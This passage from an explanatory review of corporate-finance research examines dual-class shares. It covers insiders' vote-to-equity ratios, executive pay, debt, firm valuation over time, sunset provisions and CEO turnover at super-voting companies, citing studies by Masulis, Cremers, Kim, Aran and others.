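Masulis and colleagues repeated each test on companies where insiders had at least half the votes, and again on a sample that added single-class companies. The table gives the effect of raising the ratio by one, for instance from 1.5 to 2.5.

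| Outcome | All dual-class companies | Insiders with at least half the votes | Dual-class and matched single-class companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an extra dollar of cash | −3.7 cents | −6.3 cents | −4.4 cents |
| Chief executive's pay | +$519,000 | +$862,000 | +$491,000 |
| Five-day return on an acquisition | −0.7 points | −1.0 points | −0.5 points |
| Value added by an extra dollar of capital spending | −19.0 cents | −20.7 cents | −11.1 cents |

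All four effects are larger at companies where insiders had a majority, as one would expect if secure control makes it easier to take private benefits. The evidence for the cash result is also much stronger at these companies.

Masulis and colleagues paired each dual-class company with the single-class company whose estimated likelihood of having dual-class shares was closest to its own. They estimated this likelihood from features such as industry, size at listing and whether the company's name included a person's name. The single-class companies have a ratio of one by definition. All four effects remained statistically significant in the combined sample. However, the regression still relies partly on differences among the dual-class companies, and the pairing did not account for how much equity insiders held.

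Amoako-Adu, Baulkaran and Smith (2011) compared dual-class companies with single-class companies where control was equally concentrated, according to Casavecchia, Hulley and Yang (2024) in *Antitakeover Provisions and Debt Maturity Structure*. The dual-class companies still paid their executives more, so concentrated control alone does not explain the higher pay.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, because insiders who plan to take private benefits have a reason to sell equity first, before the price falls. Masulis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the median yearly change in the ratio was zero. Their results also held when they used each company's ratio from its first year in the sample. But neither check rules out the possibility that insiders made such plans before the IPO, when they chose the share structure.

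Poor managers might likewise want many votes to protect their jobs and little equity to limit their losses. The results held when Masulis and colleagues adjusted for the company's profitability, relative to its industry, over the previous three years. That is a rough measure of managers' ability, and they concede that an unmeasured factor could still explain the pattern. They did not have an event that changed the wedge for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. Adams and Ferreira therefore describe the evidence as mostly correlational.

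Share prices offer some support for treating high pay as a private benefit. In 160 firm-years where both classes of stock traded and pay data existed, super-voting shares traded at a higher premium over ordinary shares when the chief executive's pay was higher than the company's size and performance would predict. A similar test for acquisitions, with 58 observations, found no significant link. Adams and Ferreira cite a model by Levit, Malenko and Maug (2026) in which this premium is a poor measure of the conflict between insiders and other shareholders.

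### Many votes or little equity

The ratio of insiders' votes to their equity rises when they get more votes or own less equity. Adams and Ferreira object that Masulis and colleagues never entered votes and equity separately in their regressions, so low equity ownership may explain all four results.

Insiders at two hypothetical companies start with 40% of the votes and 40% of the equity. At Company A, they increase their share of the votes to 80%. At Company B, they sell half their equity but keep their votes.

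| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders' votes | 80% | 40% |
| Insiders' equity | 40% | 20% |
| Ratio | 2 | 2 |
| Difference | 40 points | 20 points |
| Other shareholders can outvote them | No | Yes |
| Largest loss of total value they would accept for $100 million of private benefits | $150 million | $400 million |

The regression predicts the same extra pay at both companies, about $519,000 more than at a company with a ratio of one. Company A's insiders cannot be removed and bear 40% of any loss, while Company B's insiders can be outvoted and bear only 20%. If low ownership were the only cause of high pay, only Company B would have it, but pay would still rise with the ratio in a sample containing many companies like B.

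The problem is worse at companies with the standard ten-vote share. When insiders hold all of those shares, selling some raises their ratio but reduces their votes, so the insiders with the highest ratios have the least voting power.

In the majority-control test, insiders' votes can differ by a factor of two at most, from 50% to 100%, so large differences in the ratio must come mainly from equity. The stronger effects in this group suggest that low ownership causes much of the harm once control is secure, as the incentive inequality predicts. Adams and Ferreira note a similar pattern in Gompers, Ishii and Metrick's work on company value, where the result for equity is more robust than the result for votes.

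Low ownership by insiders may do more harm when shareholders cannot remove them. If it does, dual-class shares would matter even if low ownership were the whole explanation. We cannot tell from the ratio whether this is so.

Pay is especially hard to interpret because a board may give more stock and options to a chief executive who owns few shares, to create an incentive that a large owner already has. Total pay would then rise with the ratio of voting power to share ownership even if nobody were taking advantage of shareholders.

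Evidence from companies that changed their share structure is less favorable to the agency argument. Adams and Ferreira describe the study by Bauguess and colleagues, which covered 142 switches to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. Over the three years after a switch, insiders' share of the equity fell by five percentage points on average, while their share of the votes rose by thirteen. Where insiders sold at least 2% of the company, profitability and capital spending rose relative to the industry, and the companies sold operations outside their main line of business.

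Bauguess and colleagues suggest that owners with most of their wealth in one company avoid risk, and that selling some shares makes them more willing to invest. The inequality leaves out this benefit. However, the dominant shareholders held 47% of the shares on average before the switch, and the inequality predicts only modest distortion at that level. The companies also chose to switch, so they may have had better opportunities than others.

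Kim and colleagues found a different spending problem at mature dual-class companies. When sales growth was low, and a company might be expected to cut back, these companies' investment responded less to the quality of their opportunities than investment at single-class companies did. They interpret this as founders protecting projects they had already invested in. The comparison does not use the ratio, so it avoids the confusion between votes and equity, but mature companies that still have two share classes may differ from others in ways that also affect investment.

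### Restraint by lenders

Loan contracts can impose limits that a controller's votes cannot remove. Dey, Nikolaev and Wang (2015), in *Disproportional Control Rights and the Governance Role of Debt*, found that dual-class companies have more debt than single-class ones and make more use of private debt, such as bank loans. Their loans more often contain covenants (conditions the borrower must meet) tied to financial performance, and cash sweeps, which require the company to repay the lender out of spare cash and so leave insiders less to spend.

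When a dual-class company took on private debt, its low-vote stock gained more than its high-vote stock, and more than the stock of similar single-class companies. Good news about the business alone should lift both classes, so the gap suggests that investors expected the lender to restrain the controller. Debt also weakened the link between dual-class shares and a low Tobin's q (market value divided by the replacement or book value of assets). Dey and colleagues conclude that controllers accept debt partly to reassure other investors.

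This restraint has limits. The controller decides whether to borrow, and may prefer debt simply because issuing more voting shares would dilute the controller's votes. Lenders care mainly about repayment, so they have little reason to object to high pay at a company that can easily repay its loans.

Casavecchia and colleagues found that dual-class companies still had more debt than others between 2000 and 2019, and relied more on short-term debt, which has to be renewed often and so gives lenders regular chances to review the company. But earlier research they cite found that dual-class companies are less transparent, so lenders may just be unwilling to make them longer loans.

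Creditors may also gain from a controller's caution. Xu (2020), in *Do Excess Control Rights Benefit Creditors?*, found that dual-class companies took less operational and financial risk than similar single-class companies and borrowed more cheaply. Xu argues that insiders want the company to survive so that their private benefits continue. Lenders like this caution because they get no extra repayment when a risky project succeeds. Shareholders may lose if the company passes up risky projects with high expected profits, although lower interest costs offset part of the loss. Xu suggests that the overall effect of insiders' extra votes on company value may therefore be less negative than earlier work implied.

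The findings on debt and risk are hard to reconcile, because more debt normally makes a company financially riskier. Xu also used the older Gompers, Ishii and Metrick data. Technology founders who keep control to pursue a risky plan may be much less cautious.

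## Company value and how the effect changes with age

Pay, acquisitions and borrowing costs each reflect one way a controller can help or hurt a company. The share price combines them, because investors pay for the profits they expect to receive after the controller's good and bad decisions and private benefits. Most of the evidence on dual-class shares therefore comes from comparing market value with the book value of assets, usually as Tobin's q, according to a review of US studies on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020).

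### What a share price can and cannot reveal

Suppose investors expect a company to pay $10 a share every year forever and want a return of 10%, so they will pay $100 a share. If they expect insiders to divert a tenth of the money, they will pay $90 for the remaining $9 a year and still earn 10%. Whoever sold the shares at the IPO bears the cost. Returns fall below normal only if insiders take more than investors expected, so researchers look for expected harm in Tobin's q and for surprises in returns.

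A low price can also reflect risk. If investors think the company is riskier than others and want 11.1% a year, they will pay $90 for the full $10. Nobody diverts anything, and the buyers earn more than the usual return. The two companies would have the same q but different later returns.

Tobin's q also has a weakness for technology companies because book assets leave out much of what they build, including software and research. Their q can therefore be high for reasons unrelated to governance. This makes comparisons between a software company and a newspaper chain unreliable, and much of the disagreement in this research comes from which companies researchers compare.

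### Discounts in the 1990s

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found no reliable abnormal return (a return above or below what a stock's risk would justify) on a portfolio of US dual-class companies between 1995 and 2002. They concluded that share prices already reflected the dual-class structure.

Dual-class companies had a lower q, measured relative to each company's industry, than other companies, but the difference was statistically significant in only one type of regression. The link between q and the wedge, the gap between insiders' votes and their equity, was stronger. Among dual-class companies, q was higher where insiders owned more equity and lower where they had more votes.

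Gompers, Ishii and Metrick reported the same pattern for sales growth, capital spending, and research and advertising in their 2004 draft, *Incentives vs. Control*. They found that companies spent less when insiders had more votes, and attributed this to entrenched managers who invest too little.

Low value could also lead managers to seek extra votes as protection, since a cheap company attracts takeover bids. Gompers and colleagues tried to rule this out with instrumental variables. This method requires a trait, called an instrument, that affects a company's share structure but has no other connection with its value. The researcher then uses only the differences in ownership that the trait predicts. Their instruments were traits from the time of listing, such as whether the company's name included a person's name.

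Adams and Ferreira doubt that having a person's name in the company's name is a valid instrument, because it often signals that a founder or family is present, and both affect value in other ways. Gompers and colleagues had already dropped media industry membership as an instrument after finding it was related to q.

The instruments were also weak, meaning they predicted ownership poorly. The usual test of instrument strength is an F-statistic, which should be at least ten. In the instrumented regressions, insiders' votes lost almost all their statistical significance, while insiders' equity mostly kept it.

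The most informative comparison covers the roughly 40% of dual-class companies where insiders already had control through a majority of the votes but owned less than half the equity. More insider equity was associated with a higher q in three of five instrumented tests, but the F-statistics were below ten. According to Adams and Ferreira, the benefit of insider equity is the only finding that survived all the methods Gompers and colleagues tried. This finding supports the incentive argument but is weak evidence of cause and effect.

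Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008), in *What's in a vote?*, tested whether investors pay less for dual-class shares from the start. They followed 2,622 companies that went public between 1990 and 1998, 253 of them dual-class. At the end of the IPO year, investors paid an average of $18.87 for each dollar of yearly earnings at dual-class companies and $20.83 at single-class ones, a discount of 9.4%. The discount in q was 14%.

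The gap lasted for at least five years. Smart and colleagues estimated it for each of six years with two measures of value, adjusting for industry, size, growth, debt and profitability. Dual-class companies were priced lower in all 12 estimates, nine of which were statistically significant.

However, dual-class companies were about as profitable as the others, and their shares showed no abnormal returns in regressions that allowed for risk. This matches the example of the $90 share, where investors expect the cost and pay less at the outset. Smart and colleagues attribute the discount to the difficulty of replacing insiders. When 37 of the companies unified their shares, prices rose by 5% to 6% around the date of the change, and this rise closed between a fifth and a third of the gap. But companies choose when to unify, and may do so when they expect good results.

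### A premium for young companies

Later data show a premium at listing instead of a discount. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, studied 8,277 US companies that went public between 1980 and 2019, including 695 with dual-class shares. They paired each dual-class company with a single-class company in the same industry that had listed within two years of it and had between half and twice its assets. If several companies qualified, they chose the one with the closest pre-IPO profitability. This produced 563 pairs.

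| End of year (1 = IPO year) | Dual-class q, matched | Single-class q, matched | Difference, matched | Difference, all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 2.81 | +0.39 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.22 | +0.18 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 1.76 | 2.06 | −0.30 | −0.51 |
| 9 and later | 1.72 | 1.89 | −0.17 | −0.39 |

The valuation premium for dual-class companies was about 14% at listing and had disappeared by year five. When Cremers and colleagues adjusted for size, profitability, debt and other traits, the premium lasted until year six, then became a discount that settled at about 0.2.

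The last column of the table shows no early premium because it compares dual-class companies with all single-class ones. The single-class companies were typically smaller and younger, did more research and worked in different industries. Adjusting for these traits produced an early premium of about 0.2 in the full sample too. Differences between samples also help explain why Smart and colleagues found a discount at listing. Adams and Ferreira point out that the dual-class companies of the 1990s included many carve-outs from parent companies and few founder-led technology companies.

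Cremers and colleagues could not match 132 dual-class companies, mostly because no single-class company of similar size had listed at the right time, so the matched results may not hold for the largest listings. The number of dual-class companies in the comparison also fell from 559 in the first year to 224 in the eighth, as companies unified, merged or left the market, so the later averages cover only those that remained. The timing of the switch to a discount is also uncertain, because in two of three further tests it came only in year nine or later.

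The premium came mainly from companies with founders in senior management. In the IPO year, dual-class companies with such a founder had a q 0.70 higher than single-class companies without one. Having such a founder at a single-class company was associated with a q only 0.02 higher. Founders aged 49 or younger at the IPO accounted for most of the premium. Their dual-class companies had a q 0.57 higher over the first six years, but it then fell by 1.13, leaving them at a discount. These results are consistent with the argument that a young founder's plans need protection for a time.

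Cremers and colleagues link the later decline to the wedge, the difference between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity. At dual-class companies, the wedge grew from 15 percentage points in the IPO year to 23 eight years later, while insiders' average equity fell from 44% to about 34%. Companies whose wedge had grown by years seven and eight lost about 0.5 of q relative to single-class companies. The loss was about 0.2, and not statistically significant, at companies whose wedge had not grown.

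The wedge between founders' votes and their equity can grow without any change in their voting power, as it did at Google. Between 2005 and early 2014, Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up about 26 million of their ten-vote shares, and their combined equity fell from 26.3% to 13.9%. Their share of the votes stayed at about 56% because other early holders gave up about 33 million ten-vote shares, which became one-vote shares and so raised the voting weight of the shares the founders kept. If only the founders had sold, their share of the votes would have dropped to 43.5%.

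None of this shows that dual-class shares caused the premium. Companies that investors are eager to buy may get both a high price and unequal votes, and their value may fall later as the excitement fades. Cremers and colleagues found no sign that the dual-class companies had better growth prospects, since their sales grew 41.9% a year over the first three years, compared with 39.9% at the matched companies, but they accept that they cannot rule out this explanation. Excitement alone would not explain why value fell most at companies where the wedge grew, but the founders and investors who sold most may also have expected the weakest results.

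### Companies that change their share structure

Kim and colleagues, whose model predicts a premium that fades with age, studied companies that switched between single-class and dual-class shares. Their data run from 1971 to 2022 and cover 1,151 companies that had dual-class shares at some point. The main tests use 186 switches to dual-class shares and 224 switches to a single class, known as unifications.

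Kim and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose q rises from 1.5 to 1.9 at companies that adopt dual-class shares, and from 1.5 to 1.7 over the same years at companies that keep a single class. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. This removes any fixed difference between the groups and any change that affects both equally. The estimate is right only if q would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the switch. The researchers found no significant difference in trends over the five years before a switch, which supports this assumption but cannot prove it.

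In the year a company adopted dual-class shares, its q rose by 0.21 relative to the comparison group. The gain stayed roughly level for five years, then shrank, and after ten years it had essentially gone. Unification had the opposite effect, although the estimates are less precise because few companies were available for comparison:

| Years after the switch | Effect of adopting dual-class shares on q | Effect of unification on q |
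|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | +0.19 | −0.42 (not significant) |
| 4–7 | +0.18 | −0.67 |
| 8–11 | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.44 (not significant) |

When Kim and colleagues compared the adopting companies only with closely matched ones, the early gain shrank to about 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant. Many of the switches date from the takeover wave of the 1980s, before the 1994 rule against reducing existing shareholders' votes, so they may be weak evidence about founders who choose the structure at an IPO today.

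A separate test used the New York Stock Exchange's old ban on unequal votes. Kim and colleagues compared 22 companies on other exchanges that adopted dual-class shares between 1980 and September 1986 with similar NYSE companies that kept one class. From the fifth quarter after the switch, q was about 0.28 higher at the dual-class companies. The sample is small, and the NYSE had stopped enforcing its ban in 1984, so some NYSE companies may have kept one class by choice.

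Kim and colleagues used patents to measure founders' effort, counting how often later patents cited a company's patents over the next three years. Citations rose after companies adopted dual-class shares and kept rising. Eight to eleven years after adoption, these companies were 12.7 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to produce patents that others cited. Most of the gain came from companies that began to produce cited patents, with no clear increase among those that already did. Unifying the share classes led to fewer citations.

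An earlier version of the research, by Kim and Michaely in 2019, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Adams and Ferreira, it found that innovation at dual-class companies deteriorated with age relative to single-class ones. The newer work covers more years and studies switches directly. It also adds patents that a standard database omits for many companies with several share classes, which may explain part of the change in results.

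The results for q fit the prediction that dual-class shares matter most where a founder's work is of little use outside the company. In the first years after adoption, q rose by 0.34 in industries with more specialized workers and equipment, but by only 0.03 in other industries. However, the increase in patent citations after adoption was not concentrated in the specialized industries, which fits the theory less well.

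Kim and colleagues also measured share returns over the seven trading days around 116 announcements of dual-class plans and 61 of unifications. They divided the companies at 12 years since listing:

| Announcement | Average return, 12 years or younger | Average return, older than 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of dual-class shares | +2.9% | −0.6% |
| Unification | −0.3% | +4.9% |

Investors welcomed unequal votes at young companies and welcomed their removal at older ones. They barely marked down older companies that adopted them.

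Investors have welcomed unification at older companies, which is hard to reconcile with the long-run fall in q. The long-run estimates may differ because they combine young and old companies. Cremers and colleagues found that q rose by an average of 0.14 in the year of a unification, but they did not compare this with the change at other companies.

Kim and colleagues studied 114 companies where both share classes traded. They found that the premium on super-voting shares was 9.6 percentage points higher for companies in the oldest quarter by age than for those in the youngest, after adjusting for fixed differences between companies. They interpret this as a sign that insiders' private benefits of control grow as companies age. Adams and Ferreira note that votes may also become more valuable as insiders' stakes shrink and the outcome of a vote becomes less certain.

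### The dispute over time limits

Few controllers give up their dual-class shares, even though the benefits may fade as the company ages. Cremers and colleagues found that only 124 of 695 companies, about 18%, unified their shares into a single class within nine years of listing. The rate peaked between years four and six and then declined. A founder with 11% of the equity gets only 11 cents of each dollar that unification adds to the company's value, but gives up control.

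Cremers and colleagues therefore see a case for a time-based sunset no earlier than seven years after the IPO, with public shareholders voting on whether to extend the structure. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, asked the NYSE and Nasdaq to require sunsets within seven years for new listings. In 2021 a panel of the US House of Representatives considered a bill with a seven-year limit.

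Kim and colleagues warn that such limits would weaken founders' effort from the first day. In the earlier numerical example, a seven-year limit would cut the extra effort from 20% to about 2%, and a 20-year limit would cut it to about 9%. A company that converts its shares in year seven may avoid a later discount, but it may also have been worth less in the first six years.

Their direct evidence for this is thin. Unification had no visible effect on q at companies whose charters contained a sunset, but lowered it at companies without one. Kim and colleagues suggest that founders who expected a sunset had put in little extra effort, so less was lost when the shares were unified. But companies choose whether to have a sunset, and founders who accept one may differ from those who refuse. Most existing sunsets also depend on the controller's ownership or on a transfer of shares, so they provide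 little evidence about sunsets with a fixed date. In their 2019 version, Kim and Michaely were more favorable to limits and suggested that the most effective would be those that controllers cannot avoid, such as a trigger based on age or periodic votes by the public shareholders.

The right date for an automatic limit is also unclear. Cremers and colleagues found a discount from about year seven, but in Kim and colleagues' broader comparison of companies since listing, dual-class companies had a higher q for most of the first decade. The difference became significantly negative only at around 50 years. Both results are averages, and an automatic limit would apply equally to founders who are still adding value and those who are not. Shareholders could distinguish between them in a vote, but founders would then fear again that they could be dismissed once the hard work was done.

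Belgium provides rare evidence on a ban. Dual-class companies made up half of the Belgian stock market's value in 1930. The exchange then began to mark them with asterisks, one for companies that had been dual-class since founding and two for those that had become so later. Parliament abolished unequal votes in 1934. Adams and Ferreira report a study by Moortgat and colleagues (2025) in which shares of the late adopters fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose on abolition. Shares of companies that had been dual-class since founding did not react to the asterisks and fell slightly on abolition.

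The Belgian results suggest that the same rule can help shareholders at some companies and hurt them at others. But late adopters were not necessarily older companies. Share prices that all respond to one law on the same day also provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated price changes would.

### Family control and later returns

ECGI's *The wrong comparison*, written by a co-author of research on US companies, reports that founding families control 89% of dual-class companies. Most single-class companies have no founding family in control. Many comparisons of the two groups may therefore fail to separate the effect of family control from the effect of unequal voting rights.

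Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Control risk premium*, grouped companies by share structure and family control. According to Adams and Ferreira, outside shareholders in dual-class family companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than those in single-class companies without a controlling family. Shareholders in single-class family companies also earned a premium, and ECGI reports that the difference between the two kinds of family company was not statistically significant. Shareholders in the small group of dual-class companies without family control earned no premium. An earlier draft, *The Control Risk Premium* (Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues, 2018), found low valuations only in dual-class companies under family control.

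Anderson and colleagues interpret the extra return as payment for risk. During industry downturns, family companies did 2.8 to 4.4 percentage points worse than others. This resembles the innocent version of the $90 share, in which investors pay less because they want a higher return. But Adams and Ferreira point out that skilled founders could also produce high returns, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart because families do not acquire control at random. The risk that investors want payment for may also include the risk that the family will abuse its position.

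Findings about returns also depend on the benchmark. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, compares long-run returns on dual-class and single-class listings since 1980. According to the University of Florida, the three-year returns start from the close of the first trading day, so they exclude the first-day jump that buyers in the offering often enjoy. Ritter compares them with the returns of the whole stock market and of an established company of similar size and book value relative to its price.

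Smart and colleagues used the same two kinds of benchmark for the 1990s. Over three years, the average dual-class IPO trailed the market by almost 8% but beat similar companies by almost 31%. Neither figure was statistically significant. When they gave larger companies more weight, the lead over similar companies was 26.7% and statistically significant.

More recent dual-class listings have done worse. MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026) reports that US companies that listed with unequal votes have had weaker average returns since 2011 than other new listings, though returns varied widely. At some point, the shares of 79% of them fell by more than 70% from their peak, compared with 50% of single-class companies. Investors in these companies may have underestimated the costs of founder control. But dual-class listings were especially common in 2020 and 2021, when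 technology shares were expensive, so part of the gap may reflect when the companies listed and what industry they were in.

### Harm that share prices leave out

Studies of company value suggest that companies are worth less when their controllers own little equity, and that any early advantage of dual-class shares tends to shrink as companies age. They do not support a fixed discount for dual-class shares. Even the evidence for the first two findings rests largely on comparisons between companies that chose their own share structures. Adams and Ferreira call the evidence on value inconclusive.

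A more precise estimate would still measure only what shareholders gain or lose. Suppose a company can earn an extra $300 million by misleading its customers, who lose $1 billion. If investors see a 20% chance of a $500 million penalty, they expect it to cost $100 million, and the company's value rises by $200 million. Its q rises even though customers lose far more than shareholders gain. Profitable conduct that lawfully harms workers, competitors or the public also raises q when the company does not have to pay for the harm.

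Hidden misconduct against shareholders can also raise q. A company that overstates its profits will look more valuable than an honest one until investors discover the fraud. A high valuation is therefore not evidence of good conduct, and a discount may reflect only a founder's costly but lawful projects. Measuring misconduct requires direct evidence, such as corrected accounts, legal violations and the losses of the people harmed.

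## Whether super-voting founders are harder to remove

Shareholders' main remedy when a founder wastes money or breaks the law is to put someone else in charge. But if the board dismisses a chief executive who holds a majority of the votes, that person can elect new directors to reverse the decision. If shareholders cannot call a special meeting or vote in writing between meetings, the dismissal could stand for some months, until the next annual election. Mark Zuckerberg has said he would have lost his job "at several points" without voting control, as Aran and Pollman note in *Ousted* (2023).

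If the power to replace directors protects founders, chief executives with super-voting shares should stay in the job longer than others and keep it more often after poor results.

### How long chief executives stay

Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, followed the chief executives of venture-backed US companies that went public between 2002 and 2020. They identified 79 companies that had issued super-voting shares to insiders and matched each with two single-class companies of similar market value, assets, workforce, industry and listing year. By July 2025, 162 of the 237 chief executives had left.

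Aran and colleagues used survival analysis, which treats someone who has served six years so far as having lasted at least six. An average of completed tenures would be too short because it would leave out everyone still in the job. The median time from IPO to departure was 5.6 years at dual-class companies and 4.4 years at single-class ones, a difference that would arise by chance a little less than 5% of the time.

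| Chief executive at the IPO, by July 2025 | Dual-class (79) | Single-class (158) |
|---|---|---|
| Still in post | 43% | 26% |
| Left when the company was sold or went bankrupt | 16% | 32% |
| Left a company that carried on | 38% | 39% |
| Died or left through illness | 3% | 3% |

Sales of companies explain most of the gap in how often chief executives leave dual-class and single-class companies. Excluding death and illness, 10.1% of chief executives left each year at dual-class companies and 13.8% at single-class ones. When sales and bankruptcies are also excluded, the rates were 7.0% and 7.6%, which is not a statistically significant difference.

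Aran and colleagues suggest that a founder with super-voting shares has more to lose from a sale than from a resignation. A founder who resigns can keep the votes and perhaps become chair, while a sale ends both the job and the special votes. But companies that hope to attract a buyer may choose a single class of shares, so the extra votes may not have caused the difference.

Super-voting shares may still make chief executives harder to remove, even though rates of ordinary replacement are similar, because a sale to a bidder can also replace a chief executive and dual-class companies are sold less often. At single-class companies, sales were part of the response to poor performance. A share return 10 percentage points lower, relative to the industry, went with a rise of about 0.6 points in the yearly chance that the chief executive left. When companies that were sold or delisted were excluded,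 the rise was about 0.4 points and no longer statistically significant.

Adams and Ferreira studied a broader group of 466 dual-class and 2,046 single-class companies that listed between 2000 and 2025, with or without venture capital. Among chief executives who had already stepped down, the average tenure was 3.95 years at dual-class companies and 4.66 at single-class companies. But dual-class listings are more recent, and at a recently listed company only short tenures have had time to end. Among companies that listed by 2015, tenures were longer at dual-class companies, averaging 5.61 years compared with 5.21 at single-class companies. For founders in that older group, the averages were 7.54 and 6.00 years.

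Adams and Ferreira then used survival analysis to estimate how many of the first ten years after listing a chief executive could expect to serve:

| Chief executive at the IPO | Dual-class | Single-class | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.24 years | 6.53 years | −0.29 (−0.73 to +0.17) |
| Founders | 7.25 years | 7.12 years | +0.13 (−0.50 to +0.76) |
| Others | 5.38 years | 6.14 years | −0.76 (−1.34 to −0.18) |

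When Adams and Ferreira combined dual-class and single-class companies, founders served 1.12 years longer than other chief executives. Being a founder therefore mattered more than having a second class of shares. Founder status may also explain part of the longer tenure reflected in the 5.6-year median, since founders ran 89% of the dual-class companies in Aran and colleagues' sample and only 42% of the matched ones.

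The two studies differ in how they treat companies that leave the sample. If a buyer takes over a company in its third year, Aran and colleagues record that its chief executive left in year three, while Adams and Ferreira record only that the chief executive lasted at least three years. Adams and Ferreira's estimates are therefore most comparable to Aran and colleagues' figures for ordinary replacement, and the two sets of results agree. However, Aran and colleagues' method counts even a sale the founder wanted as a removal, while Adams and Ferreira's leaves out sales that shareholders used to remove a chief executive.

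Adams and Ferreira also give a simpler measure that slightly favors the entrenchment argument. Among companies still in the data seven years after listing, they put the chance that a founder was still chief executive at 0.75 with dual-class shares and 0.67 without. For technology companies, the figures were 0.84 and 0.77. These figures exclude companies that were acquired or failed within seven years, and they cover only 134 dual-class companies. Each figure is the proportion of companies with a founder in charge in year seven divided by the proportion at listing, so a founder who took over after the IPO counts as one who stayed.

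Very long tenures are rare. Adams and Ferreira could confirm only 21 dual-class companies where the founder who was chief executive at the IPO still held the job 11 years later. They include Meta, Under Armour and Dick's Sporting Goods. Cremers and colleagues reported that almost 88% of founders in senior management at dual-class companies still had a leadership role eight years after listing. However, as Aran and colleagues point out, that figure includes founders who had become chairs or ordinary directors. It also counts founders as having stayed if they were still in place when their companies were sold or delisted.

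These tenures also matter for the dispute over time limits. Of the 79 dual-class companies, 37 had a time-based sunset, on average 9.6 years after the IPO. Only seven reached that date with the same chief executive. Chief executives' median tenure was 4.3 years at companies with such a sunset and 6.6 years at those without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Departures after poor results

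Smart and colleagues found that, among companies that listed in the 1990s, 58% of dual-class companies and 62% of single-class ones changed their chief executive within five years of the IPO, a difference that was not statistically significant. But departures at the dual-class companies depended much less on performance. Two groups of companies can have similar turnover rates even if one dismisses chief executives who perform badly and the other mostly waits for them to retire.

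Aran and colleagues tested this on their newer companies with a method developed by Jenter and Lewellen. They sorted each year of each company's life into five groups by the previous year's share return, measured relative to the industry. The method assumes that departures in the best group have nothing to do with poor performance. If P_other is the departure rate in that group, the rate P in any other group is

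P = P_other + P_perf − (P_other × P_perf)

where P_perf is the chance of a departure that good results would have prevented. The last term avoids counting someone twice who would have left for both reasons. Rearranging gives

P_perf = (P − P_other) / (1 − P_other)

At dual-class companies, 19.2% of chief executives left in the year after the worst returns and 4.1% in the year after the best. P_perf for the group with the worst returns is therefore (0.192 − 0.041)/(1 − 0.041), or 15.7%.

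| Previous year's return | Yearly departures, dual-class | Yearly departures, single-class |
|---|---|---|
| Worst fifth | 19.2% | 17.6% |
| Second | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| Third | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Fourth | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Best fifth | 4.1% | 5.0% |

Across all five groups, poor performance explained an estimated 66% of departures at dual-class companies and 59% at single-class ones. At 13% of both dual-class and single-class companies, news coverage and press releases also cited performance when the chief executive left a continuing company.

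The estimates rule out complete protection from the effects of bad results, but they are too imprecise to show whether there is partial protection. The 95% range for the seven-point difference runs from −46 to +56 points, so poor performance could matter far less at dual-class companies than at others, or far more. Which group has the higher figure also depends on how Aran and colleagues measured performance. With share returns not adjusted for industry, the figures were 43% for dual-class companies and 60% for single-class ones.

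The fourth row of the table is another reason for caution. The departure rate at dual-class companies jumped to 15.5% after fairly good returns, based on ten departures in 65 company-years. Aran and colleagues treat the jump as chance variation in a small sample. But the method attributes any departures above the best-performing group's rate to poor performance, so this row supplies about a third of the performance-related departures at dual-class companies.

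A departure after poor performance is also not necessarily a dismissal. The 66% and 59% include sales of the company and resignations by founders who hoped a new leader would raise the price of the shares they still owned.

Judging by share prices, founders with extra votes may be harder to replace than the replacement rates suggest. Over the five trading days around the announcement of an ordinary departure, shares rose by an average of 4.0% at dual-class companies and fell by 3.0% at single-class ones. Investors might react this way if founders with extra votes leave only when the case for change has become very strong. But they might also just prefer professional managers to founders. Most of the differences between the two groups of companies were not statistically significant.

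### The directors who would have to act

Insiders who elect the board might also choose directors who are unlikely to challenge them. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Baran and Forst (2015) that looked for this in 189 dual-class companies between 2000 and 2012. Where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity was wider, boards had fewer independent directors, less experience, and more employees and family members. Their directors were also older and had served longer.

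Adams and Ferreira found little difference between the boards of dual-class and single-class companies. At the IPO, dual-class boards had 7.4 members on average and single-class boards had 7.6. Non-executive directors made up 77% of dual-class boards and 81% of single-class boards, and the average director was 55 in both groups. Women held 17% of the seats at dual-class companies and 11% at single-class companies.

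These findings are compatible. Baran and Forst compared dual-class companies with each other, so their result concerns the width of the wedge. Adams and Ferreira compared dual-class companies with single-class ones, and many of their dual-class companies may have had narrow wedges. Adams and Ferreira also had no data on directors' independence, so they counted non-executive directors instead. That count would not distinguish an outsider from a chief executive's relative. At the meal-kit company Blue Apron, for example, founder Matthew Salzberg's father sat on the board while his son was chief executive.

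Even a formally independent director may hesitate to act against the person who controls the next board election. But Adams and Ferreira argue that a friendly board may monitor a chief executive better, perhaps because the chief executive tells it more. Neither study measured whether directors challenged anyone.

### How founders with strong votes lose the job

Many founders leave without being voted out. Aran and Pollman describe cases in which founders who held a majority or a large share of the votes resigned under pressure from investors, lenders, regulators, employees or the public. Votes protect a founder from other shareholders, but the founder still cannot force a bank to lend or an engineer to stay.

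Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of Uber in June 2017, when the company was still private. According to Aran and Pollman, he held most of the votes and could name additional directors, while the investors who pressed him to resign held about 40%. The press had revealed that Uber used a program called Greyball to evade law enforcement, and employees were protesting about a hostile workplace. Kalanick had also taken leave after his mother's death.

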